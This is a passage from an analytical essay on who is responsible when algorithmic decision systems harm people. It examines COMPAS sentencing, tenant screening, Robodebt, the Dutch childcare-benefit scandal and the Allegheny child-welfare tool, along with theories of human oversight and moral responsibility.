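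In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the court let judges keep using COMPAS but reduced its role. Judges may not use a score to determine whether an offender can live safely in the community, and they must explain which other factors support their decision. Pre-sentence reports must also warn that the method is secret, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, that some studies suggest it overrates the risk posed by minority offenders, and that such tools need continual adjustment as populations change. Chief Justice Roggensack emphasised that judges may consider the score but not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson concluded that they must put meaningful reasoning about the tool on the record.

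These rules move COMPAS in the direction Martin wants, but because of its design, a judge who knows that some scores are too high still can't tell whether a particular defendant's score is. The Loomis judge later said he would have passed the same sentence without the scores, but that is hard to verify, even for him.

### What happened to Catherine Taylor

Martin uses Catherine Taylor's case to show how a person can reduce an algorithm's role. Martin writes that the Red Cross refused Taylor a job because a background-checking firm had attributed someone else's crimes to her, and that the same kind of error then kept her out of federal housing until an official questioned it. The court record in *Taylor v. Tenant Tracker Inc* (2011), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, differs from Martin's account of the housing case.

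Catherine Taylor and her husband met a housing official in April 2010 to complete a background check. Tenant Tracker, the screening firm, returned five criminal entries. Two were for Chantel Taylor, whom a Florida court had convicted of child abuse, and three were for another Catherine Taylor, who had convictions in Illinois for theft, forgery and drug possession. Both women had the same date of birth as the applicant. The official, Wanda Taylor (no relation), doubted the entries for Chantel, then saw that the woman in Illinois had a tattoo on her left ankle, which the applicant did not. The official approved the family that day, and Tenant Tracker sent a clean report the next afternoon. The Taylors never got their housing voucher, because the applicant had found work and the family's income was now too high.

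The official did what Martin says she did, but the report's design helped her. The report listed names and physical details that she could compare with the woman in front of her, and it included a warning to subscribers to confirm a match with other identifying information. A report that showed only "criminal record: yes" would have given her nothing to check.

With its warning, Tenant Tracker also left the checking to the housing authority. Martin's four designs imply that this shifts much of the responsibility away from the firm. That seems too generous to the firm, which produced a clean report within about a day once it had more information and could have asked for that information at the start. The software included Chantel because a stricter match would miss some applicants who do use aliases, but the firm could have kept the broad search and checked the matches before sending them.

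Firms could defend automated screening on grounds of cost, but checking only the possible matches by hand may add little. According to the CFPB (2022), the US consumer finance regulator, most tenant-screening firms appear to rely on cheap automated retrieval of court records, and checking by hand can cost seven times as much. Suppose an automated search costs \$2 and a manual one \$14, and 50 of 1,000 applicants have a possible match. Checking everyone by hand would cost \$14,000. Searching automatically and then checking only the 50 matches by hand would cost \$2,700, or 70 cents more per applicant than automation alone. This wouldn't find criminals whom the search missed, but it would catch most errors of the kind Taylor suffered.

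American law requires less of such firms than Martin does. The district court ruled against Taylor because the statute requires reasonable procedures and she hadn't shown that Tenant Tracker's were negligent. The report listed real crimes, though she hadn't committed them. The Eighth Circuit upheld the result in *Taylor v. Tenant Tracker, Inc* (2013) because a brief episode of distress didn't count as actual damage. Orrick (2026), a law firm, reports that the same court recently ruled for a company that had relied on a state court website, which grouped two brothers' records together and listed each brother as an alias of the other. The company could trust the source because it had no notice of systemic problems. Martin's claim is about ethics, so these rulings don't refute it, but they mean that a developer can leave mistakes ungoverned in her sense and still win in court.

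### Facebook's trending news

Facebook introduced a list of trending topics in 2014. In May 2016 a news report alleged that the list suppressed conservative stories, and Republican members of Congress demanded more transparency. Abutaleb (2016) reports in *Facebook changes 'Trending' feature to rely less on human editors* that Facebook found no evidence of bias but made the feature more automated that August. People no longer wrote the topic descriptions. Facebook's *Search FYI* gave another reason for the change, that summarising topics by hand would make it hard to offer the list to more people around the world.

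Martin considers this the wrong response. Facebook thought of the list as a minor feature, but many people had come to depend on the site for news, so the decision about what to show them had become more important. Under her model, Facebook should have reduced the algorithm's role instead of enlarging it. She somewhat overstates the change, because staff continued to remove topics that weren't about real events, such as #lunch. They had done similar work before the change, rejecting #weekend and #sale, according to Facebook's *Information About Trending Topics*.

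A later change came closer to her idea of social embeddedness. Facebook's *Update on Trending* (2017) describes a row of stories from other publications that readers could swipe through after choosing a topic, which let them compare accounts. However, Facebook selected these stories by the same factors as the main headline, including how much attention each had attracted, so a popular false story might have appeared beside several other popular stories making the same false claim. To be a useful check on the headline, the other stories needed to be selected somewhat independently of it.

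The case also shows a difficulty with the threshold model. Developers choose a design before release, but a decision's importance may grow for years afterwards as people come to depend on it. A design can therefore cross the threshold without anyone changing it, so somebody has to keep monitoring how people use it.

### Uses the developer did not intend

Northpointe built COMPAS for corrections departments, and other people brought it into sentencing. Martin argues that a developer can be blamed even for a use it didn't plan, because a firm joins whatever community it sells to. By 2016, Northpointe almost certainly knew that COMPAS was used in sentencing. In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, publicised the Loomis ruling as confirming that Wisconsin could continue to use the tool to aid judges with sentencing.

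That answer works less well when a customer puts a tool to a new use without telling the developer, or when software passes through several parties. Martin's later work suggests a partial reply. The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Kirsten Martin* summarises an article she wrote with Bidhan Parmar, which recommends that organisations have systems for anticipating ethical lapses and for resilience. On this view, a developer need not foresee everything, but should find out how customers use its product and respond when it learns of a bad use. The objection therefore limits the developer's responsibility to uses the developer promoted, could reasonably have expected, or discovered and did nothing about.

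### The deployer's share

Many people outside Northpointe also contributed to Loomis's sentence. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012, and four years later nobody had completed a study of whether it worked on Wisconsin's population. A prosecutor urged the judge to use the scores for a purpose the COMPAS report warned against, and the judge did.

Martin accepts that deployers also have duties. She writes for executives who buy algorithms as well as those who build them, and advises both to ask what mistakes are possible and who will correct them. But she treats responsibility in her four designs as a fixed amount, so the developer's share shrinks as the user's grows. Two parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm. If a company sells a tool that nobody can check, and a state buys it for a purpose where checking is essential, neither can excuse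 itself by blaming the other.

Part of the trouble is that "user" covers both the reviewer and the deployer. A secret method relieves the judge of some blame for an error she couldn't have found, but it doesn't relieve the state, which could have demanded access to the method or chosen another tool. This objection is valid, and accounting for it strengthens Martin's argument. The developer is responsible for what the design prevents, and the deployer is responsible for accepting that design and for everything the deployer could have arranged differently.

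Digix both developed and deployed its algorithm, yet people there still shifted responsibility elsewhere. When employees complained about poor training suggestions, many of them for courses in English that they couldn't follow, the data scientists blamed the course catalogue and the shortage of data. They also argued that the algorithm only made recommendations, so the people who acted on them should answer for the result. Coron and Porcher conclude that staff preferred to delegate accountability, contrary to what earlier work, including Martin's, had assumed. But Martin claims that developers take on responsibility through what they build, and they can do this without wanting to. The study is also narrow. One researcher worked on the training project without telling colleagues that she was studying it, and both formal interviews were with data scientists.

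### Understandable output and the overworked reviewer

The Digix data scientists used transparency to shift blame. Martin's scheme makes users mainly responsible when the developer explains the algorithm clearly and users can see and correct its mistakes. Under that scheme, a developer could reduce its responsibility by adding charts and an appeal button, even if it knows reviewers will have only 15 seconds to read the product's output.

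Martin has no good reply to this objection. Her scheme covers what a design permits, but whether a reviewer can find a mistake also depends on time, training and the authority to disagree. A benefits officer with 200 cases to clear by the evening has no time to use a screen that takes ten minutes to study, yet its presence gives others more reason to blame her for mistakes. She may become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system over which she had little control.

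The scheme can be repaired if responsibility passes to reviewers only when they can do the task under their actual working conditions. The developer should then find out what those conditions are likely to be, and the deployer has to give reviewers enough time. A vendor that tests its product with rested volunteers and sells it to an understaffed office has not shown that the reviewers there can control its mistakes.

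### When more human judgement means more errors

The threshold model gives people a larger role in the decisions that matter most, but a person and an algorithm together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Involving a person in these decisions could therefore mean accepting more wrongful detentions or missed cancers.

Martin anticipates some of this. She tells executives to compare the frequency and distribution of an algorithm's mistakes with those of the people it would replace. Her argument is also about whether mistakes last. Suppose an algorithm alone gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong and nobody can challenge them, while an arrangement with a larger human role gets 80 wrong but lets people appeal. If appeals correct a share $c$ of the errors, fewer wrong decisions remain under the second arrangement when

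$$80\,(1-c) < 50,$$

which requires appeals to correct more than 37.5% of them. If they correct a quarter, 60 wrong decisions remain and the algorithm alone would have been better. Even a successful appeal may come after weeks in jail, so the true break-even point is higher.

Martin's account of the algorithm's "role" combines how many cases it decides without a person and how far people can examine and challenge what it does. The model is easier to defend if we separate the two. A system that decides every case automatically could still have published rules, explained inputs and an easy appeal for everyone, while one that leaves every decision to an official could show that official nothing but a secret score. Important decisions plainly call for more scrutiny, but whether they also call for a person in each case depends on how well people do that particular job, and on whether one thinks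 the person affected is owed a human decision regardless of accuracy. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that important decisions always need more human judgement, but not against the claim that they need more ways to find and fix mistakes.

### The person the decision is about

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises writing on human oversight for focusing on the professional who operates a system. Researchers ask whether a judge, doctor or caseworker makes sound decisions with an algorithm's help. Ji thinks they should also ask whether the person subject to those decisions can still understand, question and reshape them.

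Ji's objection is aimed at the wider literature, but it also applies to Martin's four designs, which differ in what users can see and correct. Coron and Porcher illustrate social embeddedness with users who compare their own classification with those of similar people. This example fits an employee who receives a training suggestion, because she is both the user and the person affected, but it doesn't fit a job applicant or a defendant. In the cases above, users and the people affected had very different opportunities to see and correct mistakes.

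| Case | What the reviewer could do | What the person affected could do |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | The judge could compare the scores with other evidence and give them little weight, but couldn't see how the tool produced them | Loomis could check the recorded answers and dispute the scores, but couldn't examine the weights |
| Tenant screening | The official could compare each entry with the applicant and dismiss it | Taylor could protest in the meeting, but not before the firm had sent the report |
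| Digix's CV ranking | Recruiters received an explanation and could ignore the ranking | Applicants didn't know that the company was using it |

Digix received more than 100,000 CVs a year. In one test, the algorithm's top 20 candidates for a job matched a recruiter's in 84% of cases, and a data scientist called the remaining differences "socially acceptable", by which he meant acceptable to the recruiters. For applicants, he said, the only issue was being able to rule out discrimination if someone appealed. An applicant whom the algorithm ranked too low would have had trouble appealing, because she had never heard of the software.

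Martin does consider the people affected. She criticises COMPAS partly because defendants couldn't question it, and counts harm to people's rights and dignity among the ways algorithms carry values. She and her co-authors also want affected parties, as well as users, to understand how an algorithm reaches its decisions. But under her scheme, a design could still get the highest rating if it gave full information to a recruiter and none to an applicant. She could meet the objection by asking whether each design also lets the person affected identify, judge and correct a mistake.

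Ji wants more than this, though the paper is mainly about choices that shape a life, such as a career, where people may not yet know what they want and an algorithm can make one future look more certain than it is. That concern applies less to Loomis, who knew he wanted to stay out of prison. One of Ji's proposals, "counterfactual reparation," does fit these cases. It would require institutions to keep records of the assumptions behind a recommendation, let people revisit it, and help them return to opportunities it closed off. Tenant Tracker corrected Taylor's report in about a day, and the official had already approved her. But if the Red Cross turned her down because of another woman's convictions, a corrected report would not have given her the job.

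## Three public systems and what their design did to people

When a public office's use of an algorithm harms people, the algorithm's design is only one possible cause. Martin's argument focuses on the developer, but how much people lose often depends on rules the developer didn't write. Well-documented cases from Australia, the Netherlands and Pennsylvania let us examine three causes separately: the model (the data and calculation that produce the output), the workflow (who acts on the output, on what evidence, and what happens if nobody responds) and the policy (the law or political goal the system serves).

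Suppose a system wrongly flags $N$ people, the office acts against a share $q$ of them, and each of those people loses $L$ on average. The total loss is then

$$N \times q \times L.$$

The model roughly determines $N$, the workflow determines $q$ and the policy determines $L$. Because the three numbers multiply, reducing any one of them to zero would have prevented all the harm, so it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of it to the model. The causes also influence each other, since a government that has promised large savings may want a model that flags many people and a workflow that employs few staff.

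### Robodebt

Under the scheme commonly known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services tried to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, published its findings in July 2023, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces long extracts from them. The department compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared while on benefits. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, software divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and raised a debt for any benefit above what that average would allow. But Australian law bases benefits on what someone actually earns in each fortnight.

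In an invented example, a student's benefit is A\$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A\$150. She earns A\$2,000 a fortnight for 10 fortnights of the year and claims nothing, then has no work and claims the full A\$600 in the other 16. She has received exactly what she is owed. But the software averages her A\$20,000 over all 26 fortnights, giving about A\$769 each, which would reduce her benefit by about A\$310. It therefore calculates an overpayment of about A\$310 for each of the 16 fortnights she claimed, or about A\$4,950 in all, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

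Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Someone who earned A\$300 in every second fortnight and declared none of it would owe A\$975 under the same rules, but because her income averages A\$150 per fortnight, she would appear to owe nothing. Averaging was therefore a poor way to detect overpayments, even for an official who cared only about the budget. It suited students especially badly because, as Austaxpolicy points out, the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

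None of this required machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission describing a rigid set of business rules that could take only the actions its designers had specified.

The workflow turned these bad estimates into debts. Previously, a mismatch only prompted a manual review, and the department selected the 20,000 or so most suspicious files each year. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the figure. According to barnoldlaw's extracts, staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. Recipients had to account for wages from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.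 Some had moved and never saw the letter. Others confirmed online that the yearly total was right, without any warning that the software would then average it.

Before Robodebt, no debt arose without an officer, who was the gate in Baum and Laux's terms. Robodebt raised debts by default, and only the recipient could stop one, although the recipient was the person least able to get the records. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the department's 2015 pilots, so it had reason to expect what followed. By late January 2017, it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

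The policy helps explain why the department removed its officers. The government expected a package of measures, of which Robodebt was the largest, to save A\$1.7 billion over five years. It planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 a year. Once the online system was running, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week.

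The department's plan also lacked a legal basis. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

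A human check would not have been enough to prevent the harm. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who sums up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", but that is only partly right. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still used the employer's figure to raise a debt when nobody replied. An officer who follows that rule carefully will produce the same wrong debts as the software, though more slowly.

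The main change needed was to stop treating people's failure to respond as proof that they owed money. The department could have kept the data match, chosen the largest discrepancies and asked employers for fortnightly figures before raising any debt. It could still have recovered genuine overpayments this way, but it could not have met its savings target. According to the Commission, earlier manual reviews had probably already found most of the money people owed for those years. A better workflow would have shown early on that the expected savings didn't exist, which is one reason to think the policy could not have survived without the flawed one.

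A successful appeal corrected one person's debt, but the department kept using averaging for others. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal cases and better ways for front-line staff to report problems. The government abandoned the scheme only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019.

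The department raised A\$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, and recovered more than A\$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. In a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to repay or cancel the debts and to pay A\$112 million in compensation, or about A\$280 per person. After the inquiry uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay a further A\$475 million, subject to court approval. This brought the cost of repayment and compensation to A\$2.4 billion, more than the whole package was supposed to save.

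### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax office, which also pays childcare benefit, adopted a "risk classification model" to find benefit applications that might be wrong or fraudulent. According to Amnesty International (2021), the model had self-learning elements and produced risk profiles of applicants. When the model selected parents, the tax office suspended their benefits and investigated them. An official reviewed each selected file by hand but received no explanation for its high score.

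Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* records that the model used nationality as a risk factor. According to NL Times, the tax office let a learning algorithm pick out the signals of error or fraud, and acknowledged that low incomes had also raised the risk score since at least March 2016. Even if poor families were more likely to make mistakes on their applications, for example because their working hours change often, investigators following the score would focus on the people who could least afford a suspended payment.

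People's suspicions also fed into the risk model. The tax office kept a separate blacklist of about a quarter of a million people. According to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*, the Dutch data protection authority found that an anonymous tip could be enough to put someone on the list and that nobody could get off it. Being on the list raised a parent's risk score for childcare benefit, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. A neighbour's accusation could therefore raise the score an official saw, with nothing to show that the accusation was behind it.

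The consequences depended on policy. Joop's *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel*, an opinion article highly critical of the government, describes how the tax office reclaimed the full benefit for small errors. A parent who received €10,000 and could not document €200 of her costs could have to repay the whole €10,000, rather than the €200 that a proportionate rule would require.

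Such a rule makes careful review dangerous. Suppose an honest family's file contains 20 items, such as invoices, contracts and payment records, and each has a 5% chance of containing some slip. The probability that the file contains at least one slip is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

An official who checks everything would then have grounds to reclaim the full benefit from almost two-thirds of the honest families the model sends for review. An official who checks only five items would find a mistake in about 23% of those families' files. More careful review, which deployers ordinarily want, increases the harm here because officials check whether the file contains any mistake rather than whether the parent has committed fraud.

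An official who doesn't know the reason for a flag is also more likely to search this way. If the screen showed that nationality had raised the score, she might realise there was nothing to investigate. If she sees only a high score, the easiest assumption is that something is wrong, and she has to guess what it is.

Amnesty's report describes another pressure on the tax office, which had to seize enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the costs of its fraud detection and show that it worked. An office in this position has a reason to keep a bad case open, regardless of its software's output.

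A case before a court in The Hague shows how the losses grew. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that the tax office reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from a mother over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. The office also deducted her debts from her housing and health-care benefits, and from 2017 it took enough of her pay to leave her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. The court found that the recoveries had snowballed and that the State had given too little thought to her three children, and it held the State liable to them as well as to her. Because the court treated the family as exceptional, other children can't automatically rely on the ruling.

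The data protection authority's chairman said that "the whole system was set up and used in a discriminatory manner", according to the Associated Press (2020). Tax inspectors had used dual nationality to assess claims and to look for organised fraud, so the problem went beyond one model. The authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million. A parliamentary inquiry found institutional bias and concluded that officials had hidden information, and the government resigned in 2021.

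Suppose the tax office had kept its recovery policy and changed only the workflow, so that it kept paying during an investigation and told both the official and the parent what had triggered it. Parents the model had flagged for no good reason would have kept their income, and many could have supplied a missing document in time. A parent who had made a real but trivial mistake would still have lost the entire benefit. Changing only the model would have achieved less. If the tax office had picked the same number of files at random, it would have stopped singling out people with a second nationality, but it would have ruined other families instead.

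The government has not finished compensating victims. About 69,000 people applied, and the government recognised just over 43,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). By February 2026 all recognised victims had received a full assessment, though about 7,400 had objected to the result. Parents can claim more for losses such as a home or a job. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports about 19,000 such claims by March, of which the government had settled 3,300.

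Compensating people on this scale has created a backlog. A commission that calculates each parent's actual losses had about 9,000 people waiting and would have needed another 15 years, so the government asked them to choose a faster route that mostly pays standard amounts. Joop's article objects that standard amounts ignore how long a family suffered. Even the faster routes are slow. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that by September the foundation handling many of the claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach 675 for the government to meet its end-of-2027 target. Moinat's parliamentary question that month, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), put the wait before the foundation started on a claim at 180 days. The cabinet has since sent parliament a bill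 to clarify the steps and time limits (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The American case is different because staff could, and often did, disregard the algorithm. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on records of earlier child-welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. The county later discovered that a technical fault had been giving workers wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study whether workers could tell when a score was wrong.

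The tool contains two models. One estimates the probability that the county will later remove a child from home, and the other estimates the probability that someone will call about the child again. The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score from either model for any child on the call. If a child's removal score is at least 18, the screen also displays the label "mandatory screen-in". A worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

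The fault was mainly in the live database queries, which sometimes returned zero when a family did have a record. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared each with the one the worker had seen. They analysed 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool was introduced. They left out cases where the worker had no choice, such as those the county must investigate by law. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some were far off.

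| What the worker saw | Share of calls investigated |
|---|---|
| A mandatory label | 66% |
| A mandatory label that the recalculated score did not justify | 57% |
| A score of 11–15, when the recalculated score was higher | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11–15, when the recalculated score was the same or lower | About 30% |

Workers therefore declined to investigate 43% of the calls wrongly labeled mandatory, compared with 34% of all calls labeled mandatory. They were much better at spotting scores that were too low. Investigators who visited the families in the third row offered services to more than half of them, compared with 15% in the fourth, which suggests the workers had good reason to send someone.

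The overrides of mandatory labels are harder to interpret as error correction. If workers declined 43% of the wrong labels and 34% of all labels, at least about 40% of the labels would have to be wrong for wrong labels to make up most of the overrides. Since most scores were right or nearly right, workers probably overrode more correct labels than incorrect ones. Those decisions may still have been sound, because the tool summarises a family's recorded history, and a worker may also have learned from the caller that the child was safe, or known that a colleague had visited last week. But the overrides show more clearly that workers acted independently of the tool than that they could detect its mistakes.

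The workflow made this independence possible. Workers still had the call and could look up the original records, which showed history that the faulty query had reported as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with the tool already in place would do as well, but their data can't show this. The data also don't show whether workers could notice a mistake the model made with correct records, because the records would then match the model's inputs.

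Of every 100 calls that displayed a score of 11–15 but should have scored higher, workers investigated almost 60, and about 30 of those families received services. If workers had investigated only 30%, the typical rate for other calls with the same displayed score, and had picked them without using anything else they knew, about 15 families would have received services and another 15 or so would have gone without help because of a database fault.

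The tool did change the workers' decisions. They investigated 71% of the calls whose recalculated score qualified for the mandatory label, compared with 58% of similar calls before the county introduced the tool. The overall share they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county was already investigating as many cases as it could. Policy sets that limit, so a score that is too high for one family can keep another family from being investigated. Investigated families became somewhat more likely to receive services (21%, up from 18%), and the gap in investigation rates between black and white children narrowed slightly.

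Other research is less encouraging about how staff use such scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones, but rarely changed a decision to match. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and took too little account of the family's situation. That criticism may be correct, but people can also use it to defend a decision they have already made.

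Critics also object that the two Allegheny models predict removals and further calls rather than abuse itself. The county decides on removals, and another call may come from a hostile relative as easily as from a worried teacher. A family that attracts official attention for any reason can therefore receive a high score, and families who use public services leave more records than those who pay for private ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no link between neighbourhood poverty and how often workers investigated calls that warranted a mandatory label. This is reassuring about how workers used the label, but it doesn't show whether poor families receive too many high scores. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (2020) found considerable differences between the predictors in such algorithms and those that child-welfare researchers consider important.

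The Allegheny tool has been under a federal disability-discrimination inquiry since 2022, with no public findings, according to *The Number That Knocks* (2026), an investigation by the advocacy group Project Milk Carton. The absence of findings doesn't count for or against the tool. The group's follow-up, also titled *The Number that Knocks* (2026), describes worse results in Los Angeles, where a pilot produced 3,829 false positives while identifying 171 cases at the highest risk, and the county dropped it. Los Angeles has since adopted a separate model after reporting improvements in child safety, so the record doesn't show that every such tool fails.

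### Which changes would have prevented the harm

Imagining one cause changed at a time gives a rough test of how much each mattered. The table's answers are judgements about what would probably have happened, since nobody tried these alternatives.

| Case | Change only the model | Change only the workflow | Change only the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Reliable fortnightly income data would have removed most false debts | Requiring evidence before a debt would have prevented most of the harm, but also most of the expected savings | A lower savings target would have allowed more checking, but silence could still have created debts |
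| Dutch childcare benefit | Removing nationality would have made selection less discriminatory, without reducing what a selected family could lose | Paying during investigations would have protected families with nothing wrong in their files | Proportionate recovery would have made small mistakes cheap, even for families whom the model selected unfairly |
| Allegheny | Correct data would have removed the wrong scores, but not the doubts about what the models predict | Automatic decisions would have let more wrong scores through | More money for investigations would have let the county visit more families, including some who didn't need it |

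In Australia, design caused most of the harm, if design includes the workflow. Officials chose to average income and to treat silence as creating a debt, which put the burden of acting on recipients. The law already required fortnightly figures, so neither choice followed from it. The savings target explains why officials made those choices but doesn't excuse them, because they could have told ministers that the expected savings didn't exist.

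In the Netherlands, policy set the size of the losses, and design influenced who suffered them. Discrimination was a separate wrong that a proportionate recovery rule would not have removed. If the tax office investigates a parent because of her second passport, she has grounds for complaint even if she loses no money. The total loss $L$ in the formula at the start excludes this harm, so an office could reduce $L$ to almost nothing and still treat people unjustly.

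Discretion helped people most when the person exercising it had evidence from outside the algorithm and could act on it in time. The Allegheny workers had the caller's account, and the Australian compliance officers used to have employers' pay records. Discretion did harm when officials used it to decide whom to suspect, as when Dutch inspectors looked at nationality or blacklisted someone after an anonymous tip. A rule that gives staff more freedom would allow both the help and the harm. A safer rule, at least where the office is taking money away, would make it easy for staff to drop a case and require evidence before they open one. Child protection needs a different balance, because failing to visit can leave a child in danger.

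Australia has been slow to apply these lessons. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) argues that nothing has changed. It describes current automated assessments in which a person reviewing a disputed decision can only order another assessment, so the system makes the decision again.

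## Who answers when review fails, and what the law requires

When a harmful decision gets past a reviewer, she is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the file. Whether she deserves the blame depends on what she knew and what she could have changed. Philosophers commonly treat these as two conditions of moral responsibility, the epistemic condition and the causal condition.

Suppose a benefits officer approves the suspension of a payment to a family that never left the country. If her screen showed a flight out and gave no sign that the return records were incomplete, she didn't know enough to be responsible for the mistake. But if she could have opened the payroll record in a minute and didn't bother, she is responsible for not knowing. If she noticed that the return records were incomplete but the software would have stopped the payment whatever she entered, she had no influence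 over the outcome.

Influence is less obvious when someone supervises a process that runs by default. Baum and Laux point out that a supervisor who intervenes becomes causally necessary for that result, even though the process can run without her. If she lets a bad decision through, she can still be responsible for failing to act, but only if acting would have worked; if the stop button is broken, she has no influence over the result.

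Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, add self-control as a third condition. They imagine someone whose job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Even with a clear display and a working stop button, she may fail to press the button in time. Their definition allows several people to be responsible for the same harm, so whoever gave her that job may have to answer for the lapse.

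### How blame reaches the nearest person

When an automated system fails, its operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the firm behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light only showed whether the controls had sent the signal to close it. Believing that the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The operators had influence, because they could have stopped the leak by closing a second valve, but they lacked knowledge of the leak, largely because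 of the panel. Elish argues that accounts centred on operator error draw attention away from the people who designed such systems.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes a more recent example, in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Representatives of all three companies that had produced the system blamed the police investigation. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, also blamed the investigation. He said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline.

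The Detroit investigators deserve less sympathy than the reactor operators. They could have seen that the match was wrong, and nothing forced them to act on it, so they deserve some of the blame. But the chief and the companies chose to put a system with that error rate into investigations, and punishing only the investigators would leave other detectives using the same software.

### Tracking and tracing

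The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Green notes that the idea has wide support there, although people disagree about what it means. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition with two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Robodebt fails this condition because Australian law made benefits depend on each fortnight's earnings, but the software responded only to a yearly total. The tracing condition requires that what a system does can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using it, who understands both what the system can do and that other people may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

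Neither condition requires anyone to act at the moment of decision, which makes the account useful for systems that are too fast for a reviewer. A car that brakes for a pedestrian before the driver can react may satisfy both conditions if it reliably detects pedestrians and its engineers understand its limits. The account also explains why adding a signature may achieve nothing, since a benefits system in which an official signs every letter may still fail both conditions.

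The tracing condition is hard to apply to software that many people have built. One engineer may understand the model, another the data, and a manager in the benefits office the consequences for claimants, while nobody understands all three. On a strict reading, no one then has meaningful control, and the office shouldn't use the system until somebody does. A looser reading would let the three share the role, but then each could excuse a failure by saying the others were supposed to know. The strict reading is more demanding, but it gives the office a reason to appoint someone and make sure they learn enough about all three areas.

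### A drone with one option left

A designer can make an operator safer by removing her bad options, but this also reduces her influence. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. In the experiment, 274 online participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos. In each video, the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and after ten seconds the screen showed six possible actions. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

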